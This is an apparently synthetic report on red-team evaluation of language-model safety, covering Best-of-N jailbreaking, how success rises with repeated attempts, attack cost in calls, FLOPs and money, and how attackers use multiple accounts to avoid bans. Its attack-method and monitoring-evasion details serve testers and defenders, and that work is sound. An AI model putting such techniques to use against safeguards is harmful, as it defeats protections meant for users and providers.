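# Low-cost, realistic safety testing of large language models and its budget trade-offs

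## Why one attempt per request understates the risk

Safety testing measures how often a large language model helps with harmful tasks that its developers trained it to refuse, such as writing a phishing email or making a toxic gas at home. Testers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed list of K harmful requests. HarmBench is a common choice. Its test set has 320 text requests, but researchers often drop those that involve copyright or rely on supplied context, which leaves 159.

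A test also needs an attack and a judge. An attack turns the plain request into a prompt that is more likely to get an answer. Some attacks scramble the spelling at random, some use a second language model to rewrite the request, and the simplest sends the request unchanged. The judge, now usually a language model working from written rules, decides whether the response counts as harmful. HarmBench's classifier, for example, accepts only unambiguous and more than minimal instances of the harmful behavior. An attempt is one full run of prompt, response and verdict on one request, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds.

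The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on the choice of judge. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack on the same model with two judges. After 1,000 attempts per request, the ASR was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under the other. An ASR therefore describes the combination of attack, target model (the model under test) and judge.

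Many evaluations make one attempt per request, but a model's answer to the same prompt usually varies. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, repeating until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token. At ordinary settings, even when a refusal is the most likely kind of answer, a model can refuse a prompt 99 times and comply with the same prompt on the hundredth.

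In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests, with no attack, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 answers per request from each model, across four temperatures and five random seeds. For 18 to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same verdict of refusal, partial help or full compliance. Even at temperature 0, the verdict changed between seeds for 5 to 12% of requests, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware and some noise in the judge. These are not break rates, since a change from refusal to partial help also counts. Verdicts on copyright requests were by far the least stable. Average compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0, where verdicts were least stable overall, so a low average can hide considerable variation on individual requests.

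### From one attempt to N attempts

Take one request and a fixed attack, target model and judge. Let θ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − θ, and if attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − θ)^N

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that success on individual requests follows it in real attack data. When θ = 0.002, an attacker succeeds 0.2% of the time with one attempt, 18% with 100 attempts and 86% with 1,000.

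ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Each request has its own probability θ that a single attempt succeeds, so the expected ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^N over the K requests, and the expected ASR@1 is the average θ. Models with the same ASR@1 can have very different ASR@100, as two invented examples show (own arithmetic). If attempts always succeed on 2% of the requests and never on the rest, ASR@1 and ASR@100 are both 2%. If θ = 0.02 on every request, the expected ASR@1 is still 2%, but the expected ASR@100 is 87%.

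A small test may miss the problem altogether. Suppose each attempt has a success probability θ of 0.002 on all 159 HarmBench requests. A tester who tries each request once has a 73% chance of seeing no successes (own arithmetic) and so reporting a success rate of zero. An attacker with 1,000 attempts per request would break the same model on about 86% of requests.

θ takes in every source of chance in an attempt. Feng and colleagues treat each attempt as a fresh draw of the whole chain: the attack picks a prompt, the model samples a response, and the judge gives a verdict that may itself vary. Changing any link gives a different θ.

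### The attacker's budget and the tester's budget

The attacker's budget is easy to confuse with the test budget. The attacker's budget, N, is the number of attempts per request that the assessment should represent, and it rests on an assumption about how persistent a real attacker would be. The test budget is the total number of attempts the evaluator makes, K × n for n attempts on each of K requests, and the choice of n depends mostly on money. A single pass over a benchmark sets both N and n to one, often without anyone having decided that real attackers would stop after one attempt.

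Testing a model also takes far more attempts than attacking it. An attacker who wants one particular answer needs at most N attempts and can stop at the first success, while an evaluator has to cover every request on the list. With 159 requests and N = 1,000, a direct test, which makes up to N attempts on each request, can need 159,000 model responses and as many verdicts. With N = 10,000, the maximum is 1.59 million of each. The evaluator can reduce this number by extrapolating, which means making perhaps n = 100 attempts per request, 15,900 in all, and predicting ASR@1,000 from the pattern of successes. The reliability of such predictions is a separate question, but they only make sense if the evaluator states N and n separately.

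### The Best-of-N study of 2024 and its successors

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that the number of attempts, N, matters. (A jailbreak is an input that gets around a model's safety training.) Its crude attack makes random surface changes to a request, sends the result, and repeats until a harmful answer appears or the budget runs out. It needs no access to the model's internals. The researchers tested it on the 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 10,000 varied prompts per request at temperature 1. A GPT-4o judge graded the responses, and people checked by hand every response it flagged. Partial information counted as a success if it was relevant to the harmful request.

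When each plain request was sent once, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of 159 (0.6%). With 100 varied attempts per request, the figure rose to 41%, and with 10,000 it reached 78%. At 10,000 attempts, GPT-4o reached 89% and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 50%, although Gemini had given no harmful answers when each plain request was sent once. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of a run with 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o at only $9, and that run drew harmful answers to half of the requests.

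The jump from 0.6% to 78% combines the effects of trying more often and varying the prompt. To separate them, the researchers also sent the unchanged request 500 times. Across three commercial models, varied prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repetition did, so variation accounted for most of the increase on those models. Variation also made the attack less dependent on temperature, because the changing prompts added their own randomness. At temperature 0, the success rate fell by only 0.7 points on one model and by 27.7 on the worst-affected one.

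Prompts that worked once often failed when repeated. When the researchers sent a successful text prompt another 100 times at temperature 1, it produced a harmful answer about 30% of the time on average. An evaluator who replays a known jailbreak once and sees a refusal may therefore wrongly conclude that the developer has fixed the problem.

Later work has confirmed the main finding and qualified it. The conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack also works on reasoning models such as o1. Feng and colleagues used the same type of attack on the newer GPT-4.1-mini and measured a 92.6% success rate at 1,000 attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it on three open models, with success rates of 89%, 92% and 62% at only 100 attempts. They then added SAGE, a defense that instructs the model to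 assess a request before answering it, and the rates fell to 3%, 0% and 0%, which shows that persistence alone does not beat every system. SAGE did much worse against another type of attack, which re-encodes the request. On Llama-3.1-8B, that attack's success rate rose from 4.7% at one attempt to 67% at 100 attempts, although only 24 of the 100 requests yielded an answer with operationally useful detail.

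Studies also disagree about the shape of the curve. The 2024 study found that success grows with N roughly as a power law, which would let testers extrapolate. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) ran up to 10,000 attempts per request on open models and found that success keeps rising, but with an exponent that drifts as N grows.

None of these follow-ups covers a current flagship model. Feng and colleagues left out the most expensive frontier models for budget reasons. The evidence that success rises with the number of attempts is strong, and for undefended models I think it is as strong as one could ask for. But the percentages were measured on particular systems, many of them already superseded.

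### Harmful answers without any attack

Repeating a request can be enough to get a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used the 313 requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark without any attack prompt and sampled 10,000 answers per request from five open models at temperature 1. For comparison, it also took one greedy answer per request. A fine-tuned judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

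| Target model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, that is five requests compared with about 230. The first column gives the figure a tester would get from a single greedy pass. It is not strictly ASR@1 at the second column's temperature, because greedy decoding does not sample.

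Judge error is a concern with 10,000 answers per request. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless (own arithmetic). Angell and colleagues list judge error as a limitation of their work. The Olmo row is somewhat reassuring, because the same judge checked as many answers there and flagged only 17.9% of requests. If the judge's false-alarm rate is uniform, it is at most about 2 in 100,000. Unless the judge errs much more often on other models' answers, false alarms cannot account for the rates of 64% or 74%.

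*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) also found that repeated sampling exposes more risk. Without using an attack, it sampled 1,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 100 HarmBench requests and got at least one harmful answer for 65% of them. Its threshold for harm was somewhat looser than that of the previous measurement. Both results are for small open models, and repetition alone was far less successful against the commercial models in the 2024 study.

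### Rankings that change with the budget

Testing with one attempt per request can also rank attacks and models in the wrong order, because their success rates don't all rise by the same factor with more attempts. Feng and colleagues compared random text variation with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial additions to a prompt, as attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM was ahead at one attempt, but text variation had overtaken it by 15 attempts and led by 92.6% to 75.2% at 1,000.

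The reason is how θ varies between requests. The distributions that Feng and colleagues fitted imply an ASR@1 of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for text variation (own arithmetic from the fitted values). For ADV-LLM, θ is close to one on some requests and close to zero on many others, where further attempts add little. Text variation rarely has a high θ, but it leaves fewer requests with almost no chance of success, and even a modest chance per attempt makes at least one success in 1,000 attempts nearly certain.

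The safety ranking of models can also change with the number of samples per request. Under one optimization-based attack, Beyer and colleagues found Gemma 3 1B safer than Llama 3.1 8B at one sample, with attack success rates of 20% and 37%. At 50 samples, the rates were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. The second gap is only eight requests out of 100, so the new order is less certain than the old one, but Gemma's apparent advantage had clearly gone. Angell and colleagues saw Llama-3.1-8B fall behind Qwen2.5-7B only after 1,000 samples per request.

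The same effect applies to defenses. On Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE, which stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, with a separate classifier that stopped 95.6%. SAGE let through about a twentieth as many attempts, but after 100 attempts on each of 100 requests, the attacker had succeeded at least once on 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. If every attempt that got past a defense counts as a success, SAGE allowed about 20 successes across 12 requests, and the classifier allowed about 440 across 10 (own arithmetic).

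## Deciding what attacker budget the test should represent

If the ranking of attacks, models and defenses depends on N, the evaluator has to choose N early, which means deciding who the attacker is. A curious user with one account, a fraudster with a thousand dollars and an organized group differ in how many attempts they can make, whether they improve as they go, and what happens when the provider notices them. An attacker who downloads an open model can query it for as long as the hardware lasts, and nobody can ban them, while one who attacks a hosted model pays for every answer and leaves a record with the provider.

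Researchers have stated attacker budgets in attempts, calls to the target model, computation, money and hours of expert work. Each unit leaves out some of the resources an attack uses, so an attack that looks small in one unit can be large in another.

### Attempts and calls to the target model

An attempt takes one call to the target model with random text variation, but can take many with an attack that unfolds over a conversation. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which measures how far AI agents assist with illicit tasks over several turns, therefore limits both the number of attack strategies and the number of turns per strategy. It treats the outcome as the time until the first jailbreak, which distinguishes a success on the second turn from one on the last.

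Anyone can count calls, even on a closed model. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 11 attacks the same budget of at most 100 target calls per request. They used 200 HarmBench requests and five target models, and stopped at the first success. Every response the target generated counted as a call, including refusals, blocked responses and the warm-up rounds that some attacks need. The table gives averages over the five models for six of the attacks.

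| Attack | Type | Success within 100 calls | Average calls used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | a second model rewrites the request and embeds it in a scenario | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | eight fixed templates | 90.7% | at most 8 |
| Best-of-N | random text variation | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | a second model grows and prunes a tree of prompts | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | a second model builds up a store of strategies | 61.7% | 51.2 |
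| PAIR | a second model revises the prompt after each response | 60.8% | 47.8 |

Here too, which attack does better depends on the budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led random variation by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls but trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% at 100. On GPT-4o, however, TAP still led at 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%.

Counting only target calls leaves out the attacker's other work. In a second experiment, with 20 target calls per request, TAP made about 50 calls per request to its own attacking model and ReNeLLM made about 19, while random variation made none. He and colleagues report these attacker calls separately. They acknowledge that their budget also leaves out response length, API prices and the labor of writing templates by hand.

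The same experiment shows why a test with a small budget should not use a weak attack, and why the report should name the attack as well as the budget. Within 20 calls, random variation succeeded on 7% of requests on GPT-5, 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A new combination of known techniques succeeded on 85%, 80% and 46%, respectively, with the same number of calls.

### Computation

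Counting calls makes a short template and a day of optimization on the attacker's own machines look equal if both end in one call. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps that a model performs. Running a model with P parameters on L tokens takes about 2PL FLOPs, and computing gradients adds about 4PL. The total includes the target model, any attacking model and the judge. It does not depend on the hardware, so attacks that use gradients can be compared directly with attacks that only send text.

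The researchers ran three attacks, PAIR, JailBroken and GCG, on open models for up to ten steps per request, with ten random seeds. JailBroken picks at random from eight fixed templates, and GCG uses the model's gradients to optimize a string of characters that it appends to the request. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR had a slightly higher success rate than JailBroken after ten steps, 97% against 94%. But PAIR needed 38.9 trillion operations per request to break half of the requests, while JailBroken needed 22.8 trillion. GCG had the lowest success rate, 73%, and needed the most operations, about 400 trillion. On two other models, PAIR also succeeded more often than JailBroken but needed more operations.

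Comparisons between target models are harder to interpret. From the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion one, the templates' success rate fell only from 99% to 94%, while GCG needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half of the requests. Model size accounts for most of that increase (own arithmetic), because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes about 15 times as much computation even if the model resists no better. Ehghaghi and colleagues interpret the increase as real resistance to GCG, and GCG's success rate did also fall, from 99% to 73%.

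The paper's absolute totals may leave out part of the judge's work. By the paper's formula, one call to its 8-billion-parameter judge on 2,000 tokens takes about 32 trillion operations (own arithmetic), which is more than several of the published totals for breaking half of the requests.

For hosted models, the bigger obstacle is that developers do not publish the figures the formula needs. He and colleagues add that two attacks with equal FLOPs can differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker to the provider's monitoring. I would measure the budget in FLOPs for open models and for research on attack methods, and in calls for anything behind an API.

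### Improving the prompt or sampling again

An attacker with access to a model's weights has to choose between improving the prompt further and sampling another answer to the current one. Computation is the natural unit for comparing these options. Most optimization attacks use nearly all their computation on the prompt and then generate a single answer. Beyer and colleagues found that one step of prompt improvement takes as much computation as sampling 35 answers with PAIR, 92 with GCG and 392 with a variant of GCG that learns from a judge's scores.

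In one study, researchers ran five attacks on four open models, saved the prompt from every step and sampled many answers from each. They then calculated the best way to split computation between refining the prompt and sampling answers. Matching the harm achieved by the standard version of an attack with the least computation took 100 to 200 answers, about a hundred times the usual number. Higher targets required even more sampling. With the same computation, adding samples raised attack success rates by up to 37 percentage points. Attacks with extra sampling could also match the standard versions with up to 100 times less computation. Sampling only at the end worked about as well as sampling throughout the attack.

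This is partly because much of the optimization achieved little. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts as they ran. Even GCG only made models refuse less often, without making their compliant answers more harmful.

Still, a little optimization can help. On Llama-3.1-8B, resampling the plain request 50 times succeeded on 46% of requests, compared with the 65% mentioned above for 1,000 answers. Five steps of a modified GCG followed by 50 answers reached 64%, using about as much computation as 510 answers. With 250 steps, 50 answers reached 84%, but this took about as much computation as 23,000 answers (own calculation from the average computation per step). An attacker with a small budget should therefore optimize briefly and then sample, and testers who want to represent such an attacker have to state both the number of steps and the number of answers.

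GCG needs the target's weights, so someone attacking a closed model would have to optimize the prompt on an open substitute and hope that it transfers. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized prompts on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, the attack worked on 15% of requests.

### Putting the cost into the success rate

Some researchers fold the cost into the success rate itself. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that every extra call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. A success on the first call scores 1 in their metric. A success after k further calls scores

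1 − c(k/m)²

where m is the largest number of further calls allowed and c is 0.2. Even the slowest success therefore scores 0.8. Failures score zero, and the metric is the average over all requests.

The correction reverses the ranking of PAIR, which has a budget of 20 rounds, and PAP, which rewrites the request once in a persuasive form. Before the correction, PAIR scored higher on both Vicuna (17.0% to 16.2%) and Mistral (31.0% to 25.0%). After it, PAIR scored 13.6% and 24.8%, below PAP on both models.

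I would give this reversal little weight. On all three target models, PAIR's discounted score is exactly 0.8 times its raw score, so every success received the full penalty. Menon and Cheng explain that PAIR used all 20 rounds in their experiments. The metric therefore penalized PAIR for how they had configured it, and early stopping might well restore the original ranking. The gap on Mistral is also only 0.2 points with 100 requests, and the paper does not tie the value of c to an actual chance of detection.

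A simpler measure divides the average budget used per request by the success rate. If an attack uses an average of eight turns per request and succeeds on half of the requests, it uses 16 turns per success (own arithmetic). *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare defenses against seven attacks that spread a harmful request over a conversation. It divides the budget used per success against each defense by the same figure for the undefended model. The paper's own defense, a model trained to reason about where a conversation is heading, multiplied the budget used per success by 3.1 under one attack and by 122 under another.

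The new measure hardly changed the ranking of the defenses. With eight defenses and seven attacks, only one pair changed places relative to the ranking by plain success rate, and one pair tied. This is unsurprising because when most attacks fail, the attacker uses nearly the whole budget on nearly every request, so the budget used per success is close to a constant divided by the success rate.

For the same reason, the measure is unstable at low success rates. The factor of 122 is based on successes on two of 120 requests. An earlier version of the same defense, with three successes, has a factor of 83.

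Cost per success also assumes that the attacker will accept whichever answers they get. An attacker who wants one particular answer may face a request on which θ is close to zero, so the average is a poor guide to their cost.

### Money

An attacker budget set in money can cover target calls, attacker calls and hardware together. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it costs to find a universal jailbreak, defined there as a prompt pattern that works on at least 75% of the requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The research organization FAR.AI ran the tests in June and July 2026. The team assembled 1,000 random combinations of 67 known techniques and tried each on eight requests per domain. It tried the combinations that worked on at least half of these on 24 more requests, and those that passed that round on the full set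 of 72.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro at an average of $278 each. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those prices depend heavily on how the attacker searches. Timm and colleagues also modeled an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak in a given domain. They estimate that finding one for Grok 4.5 would cost $102 to $206, depending on the domain, if the attacker first screens each candidate on eight requests, and $719 to $954 if the attacker runs all 103 test requests on every candidate. The attacker's skill matters even more. When an experienced tester chose 500 combinations by hand, 385 (77%) worked on Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random combinations.

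Where the search found no successful attack, the leaderboard gives a lower limit of $14,200 on the cost of one. This limit is the same for every such combination of model and domain, so it can't be used to rank the models that resisted the search. It also applies only to an attacker who uses this set of techniques and already owns the software that combines them. The team left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because running them across the whole test would have cost too much.

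### Attackers who learn

The formula for ASR@N assumes that attempts are independent and that θ stays constant. If an attacker reads the refusals and adjusts, θ changes, and the statistics behind most low-cost predictions no longer hold. Independent attempts can also all run at once, whereas an attacker who adapts has to wait for each answer before writing the next prompt.

An attacker can use what it learns from one request to choose attacks for the next. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) gave an attacker a library of 30 known attacks and five attempts per request. Trying the attacks in order of their past success rates worked on the first attempt for 92% of requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For GPT-5.2, it worked on the first attempt for 36% of requests and within five attempts for 77%. Using a language model to also match attacks to each request raised the GPT-5.2 figures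 to 39% and 79%. Feedback from earlier requests helped most when a defense had made the past success rates unreliable.

Such an attacker spends mostly at the start. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI agent that invents attack strategies spent $116 and about 15 hours on two runs. Testing the results on a further model cost $1 to $3. A single N per request fits this pattern badly, so the assessment should state one budget for discovery and a separate, much smaller one for each request. N = 1 may be realistic for an attacker who already has a universal jailbreak.

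Testing a system with many clumsy attempts does not replace testing it with a skilled attacker. About 6,000 attempts by members of the public failed to break one system, but Willison (2026) pointed out that this gives no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

### Bans and multiple accounts

The provider of a hosted model can cut an attack short. Quotas, rate limits, warnings and account suspensions are among the reasons He and colleagues give for why unlimited calls are unrealistic. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated learning attack that needed about 660,000 queries and set off so many alarms that many providers would normally have banned the accounts used.

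How far bans reduce N depends on how easily the attacker can get another account. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that an attacker with several accounts can evade defenses that look for suspicious query sequences within one account. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns copying a model by querying it at scale, counts both money and the ability to evade such controls as part of the attacker's query budget. It cites OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek sent queries through disguised third-party routers to avoid detection.

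A short calculation shows how much this matters (own arithmetic with invented numbers). Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability θ and that each failure leads to a ban with probability b. The chance of a success before the ban is then

θ / (θ + b − θb)

With θ = 0.002 and b = 0.01, one account succeeds 17% of the time. With ten accounts, at least one succeeds 84% of the time, close to the 86% that a single account would reach with 1,000 attempts and no bans. The 84% figure holds only if the provider does not link the accounts. If it bans all ten together, the attacker is not much better off than with one.

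### What developers and governments report

Some developers now publish attack success rates at several attempt counts, mainly for prompt injection. In that attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent reading it follows them instead of its user's. This risk differs from a user's own harmful request, but it raises the same budget question.

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If θ were 4.7% for every attack scenario, the success rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100 (own arithmetic). The gap between 63% and 99% shows how unevenly the model's weakness is spread across scenarios, which readers can see only because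 Anthropic reported results for more than one number of attempts.

The system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 gives separate results for each setting. VentureBeat reported that an attack on an agent that operates a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

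In the coding test on the Opus 4.8 card, VentureBeat reported, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Opus 4.8 looks worse than its predecessor in coding, but the comparison is fair only if both models faced equally capable attackers. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

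The published budgets include 1, 10, 15, 100 and 200 attempts, but no budget above one attempt appears in all of these reports, which makes it hard to track progress from one model to the next. He et al. recommend publishing the whole curve up to the largest budget. This requires no extra testing once the attempts have been made, and it lets readers choose which attacker budget to consider.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the attacker budget for harmful requests in expert time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of such tests. The UK government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still bypass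 every system they tested in some way.

A budget measured in expert hours accounts for ingenuity, which a count of calls does not, and it probably comes closest to what a serious attacker has to invest. Expert hours are also the hardest unit to reproduce, because the result depends on who the experts are, what tools they have and what they remember from the last model. Hours also can't be converted into N, because an expert may think for an hour and then send three prompts.

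### From money and time to N

If an attacker's attempts are independent, a budget of money and time can be converted into N. The attacker can make only as many attempts as the money buys, the time allows, and the provider permits before banning the attacker's accounts. N is the smallest of these three limits divided by the number of different requests the attacker wants answered.

The price per attempt varies widely. *The Trojan Example* (2025) reports a cost of about 0.37 cents for one round against GPT-4o, nearly all of it for the target model. Attempts on newer reasoning models cost more, probably because these models produce long reasoning before they answer. Timm and colleagues' figures imply a total of about $3,650 for the random search on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for the one on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each search made at least 40,000 attempts, so an attempt cost at most about 9 cents on Grok 4.5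 and 13 cents on Gemini 3.1 Pro (own arithmetic).

The time an attack takes depends on how many attempts run in parallel, and it is rarely the constraint on an open model. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed half an hour to an hour on one graphics processor to run and judge up to 2,000 attempts. At that rate, the same processor could run several hundred thousand attempts in a week.

The table shows this report's own calculations for three hypothetical attackers targeting a hosted reasoning model. They assume that each attempt costs 10 cents and takes one minute, and that the provider bans an account after 50 attempts.

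| | Curious user | Determined individual | Organized group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $20 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Time | 3 hours | 1 week | 30 days |
| Attempts in parallel | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| Accounts | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Requests wanted | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Attempts the money buys | 200 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Attempts that fit into the time | 180 | 40,320 | 4,320,000 |
| Attempts before the bans | 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
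| N | 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| N if the provider never bans | 180 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

Bans set the limit in all three cases, and the number of attempts before a ban is the least certain entry in the table. The provider can look it up, but an outside evaluator usually has to guess. Where it is unknown, I would report the success rate at both values of N. The price per attempt matters less. At 0.37 cents, the determined individual could afford about 270,000 attempts, but bans would still limit N to 1,000. Without bans, the one-week time limit would cap N at 40,320.

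The attacker also has to recognize when an attack has succeeded. Refusals are easy to filter out, but having a judge read every answer adds to the cost. In *AutoRISE*, the judges accounted for 54 to 72% of the spending.

An attacker who learns must first spend part of the budget on discovering a jailbreak. If the determined individual had FAR.AI's software and spent $278 on finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the remaining $722 would pay for one attempt on each of about 7,200 requests. A test of that attacker needs a strong prompt and a small N. The organized group repeats independent attempts, so a test of it needs N = 5,000.

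## Measuring a large budget directly and what it costs

The most reliable way to find ASR@N is to make at least N attempts on every request. This requires no assumptions about how θ varies between requests, so researchers use it to judge methods that use fewer attempts. Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests, for every combination of attack, target and judge, to get accurate values of ASR@N up to N = 1,000. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) also used 10,000 attempts per problem as its reference.

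A direct test has four steps:

1. Fix the K requests, the attack, the judge, and the target model with its settings.
2. Make M attempts on each request, where M is at least N.
3. Judge every response and store it with its prompt and verdict.
4. Count the successes k on each request, convert each count into an estimated chance that N attempts include a success, and average over the requests.

The settings in step 1 should suit the number of attempts, N. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that one small model solved the most programming problems at temperature 0.2 when it had one attempt at each, but at 0.8 when it had 100, because higher temperatures produce more varied answers. If the same holds for attacks, an attacker who plans many attempts and can set the temperature would choose a high one.

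Step 2 can go wrong unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks sent the same prompt every time to a target running at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Its 100 attempts amounted to one attempt repeated, although every stored response was genuine. They changed the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment. They now recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts, and reporting the median. In their corrected runs it was 0.97 to 1.00. A low value doesn't prove that something went wrong, because a filter that blocks a prompt also returns the same refusal each time.

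### From stored attempts to ASR@N

If M equals N, step 4 is simple: a request counts as broken if k is at least one. If M is larger, the evaluator can ask how often N attempts drawn at random from the M stored ones would include a success. For one request, the answer is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts all possible selections of N attempts, and the numerator counts those that contain only failures. If there are fewer than N failures in store, every selection contains a success and the estimate is 1. With 5 successes in 1,000 stored attempts, the estimated chance of success within 100 attempts is 41% (own arithmetic).

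Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator to measure pass@k, which is how often a model writes at least one correct program in k tries (k is N here). They generated 200 programs per problem to estimate success within up to 100 tries. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated tests.

Storing more than N attempts makes the estimate less noisy. In the earlier example, N = 1,000 and the request has θ = 0.002. With M = 1,000 stored attempts, the estimate is either 0 or 100%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. With M = 10,000, the standard deviation falls to about 6 points (own arithmetic).

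Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed rate k/M into the formula 1 − (1 − θ)^N gives a biased estimate. It is too low on average because the curve flattens as θ rises, so overestimating θ raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In the example with θ = 0.002 and M = N = 1,000, the estimate averages 72%, while the true value is 86% (own arithmetic).

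The binomial coefficients become too large to compute directly. The equivalent product, which *HLS-Eval* (2025) prints as a few lines of code, avoids the problem:

1 − (1 − N/(M − k + 1)) × (1 − N/(M − k + 2)) × … × (1 − N/M)

It has one factor for each success. The code first checks whether M − k is less than N and, if so, returns 1.

The estimator requires M to be at least N because it cannot choose 1,000 attempts from a store of 100. No unbiased estimator exists when N is larger than M. With M attempts, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in θ of degree at most M, whereas (1 − θ)^N has degree N, so the two cannot be equal for every θ. Any prediction beyond M must therefore rely on an assumption about θ, such as a Beta distribution fitted to the counts.

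The M attempts must also be independent tries at the same request. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations of programming agents that use the number of test cases for a single program as the number of attempts. Pooling attempts on different requests into one count would be a similar mistake. The formula also doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from refusals, because those attempts are not independent. For such an attacker, the evaluator has to run complete sequences of N attempts and count how many of the sequences succeed.

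### Uncertainty from few attempts

After k successes in M attempts, the estimate of θ is k/M, with an approximate 95% interval of

k/M ± 1.96 × √((k/M)(1 − k/M)/M)

This approximation is poor when k is small, so exact binomial limits, which any statistics package can compute, should replace it. With two successes in 1,000 attempts, the exact limits for θ are 0.02% and 0.72%. The chance of at least one success in another 1,000 attempts could then be anywhere from 22% to 99.9% (own arithmetic).

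With no successes, the approximate interval shrinks to zero width, which is clearly wrong. The exact upper limit is the value of θ at which M failures in a row would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − θ)^M = 0.05 gives

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/M), or roughly 3/M

For M = 100, the limit is 2.95%, so a request that failed in all 100 attempts may still have a θ of almost 3%. At that value, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would be nearly certain to succeed.

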